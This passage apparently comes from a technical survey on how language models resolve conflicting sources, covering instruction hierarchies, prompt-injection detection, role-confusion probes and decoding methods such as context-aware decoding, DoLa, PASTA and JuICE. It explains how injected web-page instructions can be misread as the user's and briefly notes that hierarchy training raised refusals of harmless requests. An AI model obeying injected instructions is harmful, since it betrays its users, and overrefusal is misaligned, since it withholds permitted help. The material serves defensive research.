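In the museum example, let D be the lead of French over English:

D = r − w + b + k

As before, r and w are the support for the two answers, and b is any general preference for one language. Here the support comes from the two instructions. The new term, k, is the extra support French gets because its instruction ranks higher.

Suppose that r is 3, w is 4 and b is −1. If k is 1, D is −1, and the model answers in English because other influences outweigh its representation of rank. If the model never represents whose text it is reading, k is 0 and D is −2, so it also answers in English.

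Silencing the user's instruction doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it sets w to 0 and makes D positive in both. Even a model that doesn't represent rank can follow the only instruction left. The two instructions compete in either case, so researchers have to test the representation of the source itself to find out whether rank plays a part.

| Test | Rank is outweighed | Source is not represented |
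|---|---|---|
| Probe for the source of a passage | Finds the true source, even if the style suggests another | Follows style or position |
| Patch the source signal, leaving the words unchanged | Shifts the answer towards whichever instruction now ranks higher | Finds no such signal to patch |
| Train briefly on a few kinds of conflict | Also helps with other kinds | Helps mainly with similar conflicts |

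The model may also represent the source of an instruction without using it, as Garcia found with counts in Qwen3-8B. A probe would then detect the source, but patching that representation would have no effect.

### Attention to an inserted instruction

Security researchers call an inserted instruction that redirects a model a prompt injection. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that certain attention heads attend less to the original instruction when the prompt contains an injection. They measured how much attention each head paid to that instruction from the last position in the prompt, using 30 ordinary sentences with and without an inserted instruction. They kept the heads for which

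(average without − 4 standard deviations) > (average with + 4 standard deviations)

The "focus score" is the average attention of these heads to the original instruction, and a low score signals a possible injection. On two public datasets, this score detected injections better than existing methods. Total attention to the original instruction also fell further for the kinds of injection that succeeded more often.

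The shift in attention is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show that the two instructions competed and the original lost. A head's attention weights add up to one, so any added text that receives attention must take it from something else. A head could also attend to an inserted instruction while helping the model recognise that it should ignore it. A better test would compare runs where the model obeys an inserted instruction with runs where it doesn't obey the same instruction, and then change the attention to see whether the answer changes too.

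For Llama 3.1 8B, Zeng added up how much the attention heads' output from the system's instruction contributed to the logit of the first output token, and did the same for the user's instruction. Grouping contributions by source avoids the mistake of sorting components by the answer they favour. In 25.6 percent of the conflicts, one instruction raised the logit and the other lowered it. In the rest, both moved it in the same direction, perhaps because many first words suit both instructions.

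Zeng also reports which instruction won these internal conflicts, but the measure is misleading because it divides each instruction's contribution by the sum of the contributions. If the system's instruction contributes −3 and the user's +1, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The system's instruction is then counted as the winner, even though it lowered the score of the token the model chose.

### Reading the outcome is not reading the rank

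Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. The best probe was 97 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for a classifier given only which conflict it was and how the prompt presented it. They conclude that the model contains a readable signal for resolving conflicts even though it usually follows the user. But the probe predicts which instruction the model will follow, so when the model follows the user, the signal also favours the user's instruction. The result therefore doesn't show that a signal favouring the system's instruction was present but outweighed by something else.

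In a more informative steering experiment, they averaged the directions from four probes, each trained on one conflict, and added the result to the state at layer 12. The share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt rose from 13 to 53 percent. Steering worked whether the system prompt asked for bulleted or numbered lists, and whichever of two greetings it asked for. A general preference for one kind of output couldn't do that, so the direction must interact with something that distinguishes the two instructions. This could still be their order, because the system prompt always came first. When one instruction asked for JSON and the other for plain text, steering worked only if the system prompt asked for plain text, which is consistent with a bias towards plain text.

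Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether models distinguish a command to carry out from the same command given as text to process. For example, they asked the model to execute "Calculate 24 plus 76" in one prompt and to summarise it in another. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, probes distinguished these cases very well, even when the researchers reversed the pairing of quotation marks and role used to train the probes. The models therefore represent the difference when the user's wording establishes it, which is easier than recognising it from message markers alone.

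This signal had little influence on whether agents obeyed instructions in simulated Slack messages. Llama obeyed 32.5 percent of these instructions. Editing its state along the direction that distinguishes commands from material changed the rate only slightly, to 31.6 percent. Editing along a direction derived from earlier runs in which the model had obeyed or resisted lowered the rate to 19.5 percent.

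In another test, Yu and colleagues took two prompts, one asking for the weather and one asking for a sum, and swapped the part of Qwen's state that lies along the command direction. Swapping it in layers 18 to 22 changed which tool the model chose in 82 to 98 percent of cases. Both prompts were genuine requests, so this part of the state should have been nearly the same for each if the direction represented only the role of the text. The direction evidently also carries information about the task.

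Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, patched the average state from runs that resisted an inserted instruction into runs that obeyed it. In their main tests, this reversed 77 to 92 percent of the outcomes, but only when they patched later layers. The patch may itself supply the decision to resist, so the result doesn't show that the failing runs had recognised the instruction's rank. The effect fell to about 12 percent on more varied prompts. In a large test with instructions inside retrieved text, a random vector of the same size worked just as well as the patch.

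### Markers, style and position

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether models represent who is speaking. They put identical passages of web text inside different message markers and trained probes to identify the marker from the model's state. Since the words were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

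The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. When they put users' messages inside the markers for tool results, the probes still assigned an average probability of 76 to 88 percent to "user", depending on the model, and no more than 20 percent to "tool". Text in the style of a model's own reasoning also registered as reasoning when the researchers removed all the markers. Passages from system prompts registered less as system text the further they were from the start, and adding system markers made no difference.

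In the museum example, the model might therefore treat a polite request on the page to write in capital letters as the user's. It could then apply the hierarchy correctly but to the wrong speaker, and it would have no accurate signal of the page's low rank for other signals to outweigh.

Mechanisms may still compete at an earlier stage, when the model identifies who is speaking. The model relies on markers when the style is neutral and on style when there are no markers. When the two conflict, it usually follows style. This nearly meets the definition of two competing mechanisms, but researchers would also have to show that weakening the model's response to style, without changing the text, makes it follow the markers instead.

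The probes could also have missed a weaker signal for the markers in another direction. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the role label on the same text and found that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's final representation shifted slightly, which supports the idea that such a signal can be small. A probe on that representation did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. But the representation was an average over many tokens, which could hide a signal at one position.

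Models may also differ in which speakers they represent internally. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a signal that marks a message as the model's own. Copying the signal into a user's message made models claim to have written that message. Twelve of the 25 models in the study had no such signal.

### What training adds

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and on others that conflicted with them. For the compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across messages and trained the model to answer as it would the whole request. For the conflicting ones, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The model also became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training, although the new training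 included no examples of them. That looks like a general tendency to prioritize higher-ranked instructions, but the model also refused more harmless requests, so some of the gain may have come from greater caution.

Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on four of their six kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two. The improvements were inconsistent, which fits the idea that the model had no general way of ranking instructions that training could strengthen. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models can instead learn shortcuts, identifying the system's text by the type of task it contains or by its closeness to the start, much as Ye and colleagues' probes did. Widening the gap between the position numbers that the model receives with the system's and user's tokens improved the separation of the two roles.

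More extensive training can work well. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy, including some unlike the training data, from 84 to 94 percent. The training could have strengthened an existing sense of rank or taught a new one, and the result doesn't show which.

Another defence marks the difference between instructions and data in the input itself. In *ASIDE* (2025), the application labels each piece of text as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle. In Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best. The wording of a web page can't undo the rotation, even if it imitates a user's style. If a model trained this way still obeys a page, researchers can check whether the rotation is still readable in later layers. If it is, the model had information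 about the text's source, and the failure must lie in how it used it.

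## Changing the balance while the model runs

If a model gives a wrong answer because one mechanism outweighs another, changing their relative strength should correct the answer without retraining. The simplest ways to try this adjust only the final scores and leave the model's components unchanged.

### Amplifying what a document adds

Models sometimes ignore a document in their prompt. LLaMA had a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won two. To correct such errors, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding. It runs the model with and without the document and combines the two logits for each possible next token:

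new score = (1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without it

Suppose that "Three" has a logit of 4 and "Two" has 5 when the model has the document, so it answers "Two". Without the document, the logits are 1 and 5. The new scores are then

"Three": 4(1 + a) − a = 4 + 3a

"Two": 5(1 + a) − 5a = 5

"Three" wins once a exceeds one third. The document raised "Three" by 3 points and left "Two" unchanged, and the formula amplifies that change.

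Shi and colleagues set a to 1 and tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with documents in which researchers had replaced the right answer with another name. The replacement counts as correct. LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. On Memo Trap, which uses unusual endings to well-known phrases, its accuracy rose from 25.8 to 50.6 percent.

These gains don't show that recall was the competing mechanism, because the run without the document also includes everything else that favours "Two", such as a general preference for common words. The subtraction removes that preference along with any recalled fact.

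The method can also amplify the wrong part of a document. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, asked Llama 3 70B how many steps the CN Tower has and gave it an article about the tower. The right answer was 2,579, but the model normally answered 1,776, the number of steps to the main deck. With context-aware decoding, it wrote about people who had climbed the stairs.

### How hard to push

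Wang and colleagues found that the formula reordered the leading tokens about as much when the document agreed with what the model learned in training as when the two conflicted. It should do little when they agree, because the two runs should then give similar scores. Their method, AdaCAD, chooses a new value of a for every token, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the document. This divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

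They compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, using NQ-Swap for conflicts and another set of questions whose documents they had edited to agree with the model's own answers:

| Method | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

The fixed push gains 28 points when there is a conflict and loses about 24 when there isn't, so it helps overall only if more than about 46 percent of questions involve a conflict. The threshold for AdaCAD is about 14 percent, but its gain on conflicts is also much smaller.

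AdaCAD usually makes a smaller correction than context-aware decoding, but that only partly explains its advantage. On five other question sets, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.6 percent with AdaCAD and 59.2 percent with context-aware decoding, even after Wang and colleagues had tuned *a* separately for each set. Ordinary decoding averaged 62.9 percent on those sets, so this model's overall improvement with AdaCAD came from NQ-Swap, which was designed to have a conflict in every question. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, a 2026 paper, also aims to prevent losses on questions that don't need the correction.

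### Late layers against earlier ones

A model can also supply its own contrast within a single run. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compare the final layer's probabilities with those that the logit lens gives for an earlier layer:

new score = log(probability at the final layer) − log(probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both an earlier layer and the final layer, while "Olympia" rises from 0.03 to 0.3. DoLa scores each token by the natural log of its final probability divided by its earlier one. "Seattle" scores 0 and "Olympia" scores 2.3, so the model now gives the right answer. For each token it generates, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, from a range of layers chosen beforehand. It also excludes any token whose final probability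 is less than a tenth of the top token's, since a very unlikely token could otherwise win because of a small rise in its probability.

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points and increased decoding time by only 1 to 8 percent. Choosing the earlier layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding.

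The gains don't always mean that the model recalled more facts. With the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, DoLa lowered the share of true answers from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. The combined score still rose because the model replied "I have no comment" much less often, and that reply counts as true but uninformative. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model normally gave that reply, but with DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide.

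DoLa favours whatever gains probability in the late layers, which isn't always the right answer. Halawi and colleagues found that late layers made answers worse when the prompt contained false examples, so on those prompts DoLa could amplify the error.

### Marked text and chosen features

Other methods change the model's internal computation. Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues scaled single heads that affect recall or copying, and RASteer strengthens components that are reliable on a task. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA, which lets the user mark the important part of a prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention to all unmarked text by 0.01 and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A head that originally gives 10 percent of its attention to the marked text would then give it about 92 percent.

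They chose the heads by steering each one separately on samples from several tasks and keeping those that worked well on all of them. Steering every head worked less well. In one test, they gave LLaMA 7B an old fact and a new one, for example that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball. The model favoured the new fact 58.5 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt, 87.5 percent with three solved examples, and 98.8 percent when PASTA directed attention to the new fact.

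Directing attention to one part of a prompt takes it away from the rest. In another test, GPT-J had to read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON format. Steering attention to the instruction raised valid JSON from 28.8 to 91.5 percent of answers, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25.1 to 18.6 percent, presumably because the biography got less attention than the model needed to give it. Without steering, three solved examples gave 84.2 percent valid JSON and 72.7 percent right occupations.

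Sparse autoencoders offer a narrower target. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, took questions on which a document contradicted a model's memory and separated the runs that followed the document from those that followed memory. They then selected the features whose activation best predicted which source the model would use. To steer towards memory, their method, SpARE, changes the state by

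new state = old state + α × (memory features added − document features removed)

The method removes no more of a document feature than is present, and adds a memory feature only up to its average level in runs that relied on memory. The multiplier α can still push the change beyond those limits. In tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Zhao and colleagues report that the method outperformed other ways of steering internal states by 10 percent, contrastive decoding by 15 percent and giving examples in the prompt by 7 percent.

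They apply the change to the original state because the autoencoder's copy of it leaves out too much. When they replaced the state with an edited copy, accuracy fell almost to zero.

### Heads that carry both answers

Scaling or removing heads is simplest if each head supports only one side of the conflict. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposes that influential heads divide this way, into "memory heads" and "context heads" with mutually exclusive roles. Removing one group should then let the other determine the answer. The experiments in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* show why this can fail.

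The researchers asked Gemma 2B for capital cities using prompts that contained no false statement, a single false sentence such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing", or a whole paragraph describing Beijing as the heart of France. They then zeroed the attention and MLP blocks one layer at a time. Nearly every removal made the remembered capital less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, and more likely when it contained the false paragraph.

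Some of this reversal may be unrelated to the components' roles. Almost any damage will lower a probability close to one, while a probability close to zero can't fall much further.

The results for single heads are harder to explain as damage. The researchers ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a single false sentence. For two of the top four, removal lowered that probability after the false paragraph. Removing one of these, a head in layer 9, raised the probability by 0.13 after the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. Removing either of the other two raised it in both settings, so damage doesn't always lower the probability.

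Removing several heads at once was also unreliable. The researchers chose heads whose individual removal had made the remembered answer more likely after the false paragraph. Removing the best one raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

A simplified model with two layers and one head in each shows how this can happen. The head in the first layer records which token came before each position, as in an induction head. The head in the second layer can use that record to copy a word from the prompt, or it can attend to the subject and recall a fact about it. Let C₁ and C₂ be how strongly this head attends for copying and for recall, and C₃ and C₄ how strongly it then promotes the corresponding answers. The model recalls the fact when

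e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃

and otherwise copies. The researchers also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training can produce a head that does both.

Suppose the second head is copying and adds 4 to "Beijing". Removing the first head destroys the record needed for copying, so the second head switches to recall and adds 3 to "Paris". A researcher who had classified both as copying heads would remove both, and lose the recall as well.

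The researchers' method, called JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this by saving the chosen heads' outputs during a normal run and then running the model again with

new head output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

With β at −1, the first head's output cancels out, so the second head recalls "Paris". The method then subtracts the second head's *saved* output, which supported "Beijing", and leaves its new support for "Paris" in place.

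To choose the heads, the researchers used only four examples about capitals, and kept heads that had a consistent effect in all three settings. They tuned the multipliers on separate data. The table shows how often Gemma 2B gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and companies' founders:

| Method | No false statement | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
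| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to rely on memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Removing heads | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Scaling heads in one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Running twice | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Running twice also had the best average across tasks in all six models tested when the goal was to follow the prompt. On one task, NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding did better in three of the six models.

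These results make it harder to treat recall and copying as competing mechanisms with separate parts. In the two-layer model, they compete for a single head's attention before either affects the final scores. Recall contributes little while copying takes most of that attention, and becomes strong only when copying stops. Reducing w in D = r − w + b therefore also increases r. The model could recall "Paris", but recall was barely active on the failing input, so the case only weakly meets the definition of competition.

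### From repair to cause

Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that researchers use the same operations, such as zeroing a component, to diagnose a model's behaviour and to steer it. A successful repair can therefore look like a diagnosis. The argument goes like this:

1. The model gives a wrong answer.
2. Weakening a suspected rival makes it give the right one.
3. Therefore, the failing run already contained support for the right answer.
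4. Therefore, the rival had outweighed that support.

Researchers can check the first two statements directly. The third assumes that the intervention neither supplied the right answer nor started an inactive computation. The fourth also assumes that the repair worked by weakening the rival, but it could instead have introduced a general bias or made the output less random.

Research on models that take images shows that the last assumption can fail badly. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. One remedy uses the same formula as context-aware decoding, but subtracts the logits the model produces when the picture is blurred with noise. The idea is that the model guesses more from common associations when the picture is noisy, so subtracting those logits should suppress invented objects.

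Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 7B with 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. The subtraction pushed 96.5 percent of the model's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes", and pushed correct "yes" answers by a similar amount. Adding the best single constant to every question's score gave 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 85.5 percent for ordinary decoding, and was more accurate than all three contrastive methods they tried.

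They also checked that their test could have detected a real effect. When they added an artificial correction that targeted only the wrong answers, the test detected it even when it was at most a ninth the size of the shifts the methods produced.

In written descriptions, the apparent benefit came mostly from less random sampling. Like DoLa, these methods exclude unlikely tokens, which makes the model choose its top token more often. With ordinary sampling, LLaVA scored 57.4 on a measure of invented objects, where lower is better. It scored 57.2 with the noisy-picture method, 53.4 when unlikely tokens were excluded without the subtraction, and 50.0 when it always chose the top token. Replacing the subtraction with random noise of similar size gave 51.4, better than the method itself. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already traced the improvements to a bias towards "yes" and to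 less random sampling.

These criticisms don't automatically apply to text. Shi and colleagues always chose the top token on NQ-Swap, with and without their method, so sampling can't explain that gain. A constant preference for one word can't explain it either, because the right name changes from question to question. A general preference for words from the document could still explain part of the gain, as the CN Tower answer suggests.

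Each alternative explanation calls for its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that favours competition |
|---|---|---|
| The change favours certain outputs | Add a constant to those outputs' scores instead | The constant repairs fewer errors |
| Sampling became less random | Always choose the top token, with and without the change | The improvement remains |
| Any disturbance would have helped | Change random heads, or add noise of the same size | Few errors disappear |
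| The change supplied the answer | Use only the failing run's own outputs, or a direction learned from other questions | The right answer still returns |
| The change started an inactive computation | Look for that computation in the failing run, and remove it there | Removing it lowers the right answer's score |

JuICE does well on several of these. It uses outputs saved from the failing run, so it doesn't bring in an answer from elsewhere, and attention heads chosen using facts about capitals also repaired errors about sports and founders. No constant could favour so many different answers. These results are good evidence that the models could recall the facts. It is much less clear that recall was already active before the intervention, and the two-layer model gives a reason to doubt it.

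### Choosing which side should win

Even a method that controls the balance perfectly needs a way to choose which answer to favour. Context-aware decoding always favours the document. PASTA relies on the user to mark the right text, and SpARE and JuICE need someone to choose between memory and the prompt.

The tests don't reveal this problem because they specify the right source in advance. NQ-Swap counts the name in the altered document as correct even though that name is usually the wrong answer. If a search returned the same document to someone who wanted the true answer, the intervention that raised Llama 3 70B's score to 79.6 percent would make the model less accurate.

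Zhao and colleagues found that probes on a model's middle layers could detect whether a document contradicted the model's memory, and AdaCAD measures how much the document changes the model's predictions. Neither method shows whether the document is right, since a recent news report and a forged one could contradict the model equally strongly. Deciding whether to follow the document takes other information, such as its date, its source or what the user asked for.

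An instruction in the prompt can provide some of this information and can change with every request. In the experiments on capitals and other facts, telling Llama 3 8B to rely on memory raised its accuracy after a false sentence from 11 to 70 percent. After a false paragraph, the instruction raised accuracy only from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, while running the model twice raised it to 84.7 percent. But this was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison probably understates what prompting can do in a newer assistant.

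Minder and colleagues showed with Llama 3.1 8B that fine-tuning can teach a model to switch between the two sources on request. The training has to cover both cases, because a model trained only to follow documents will also follow false ones. Training for other purposes can shift the balance too. Goyal and colleagues found in 2024 that some instruction training made models rely more on memory.

There is less evidence about larger models. The 2025 experiments with JuICE and the 2026 tests by Bendre and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in Wang and colleagues' 2024 study had 70 billion. Context-aware decoding and JuICE also need a second run, so each answer takes more computation. All of these methods require access to a model's scores or internal states, which companies often don't provide for their best models. Outside users of those models mostly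 have to rely on prompting. Developers can also retrain them, as Guo and colleagues did when they improved GPT-5 Mini's handling of conflicting instructions.
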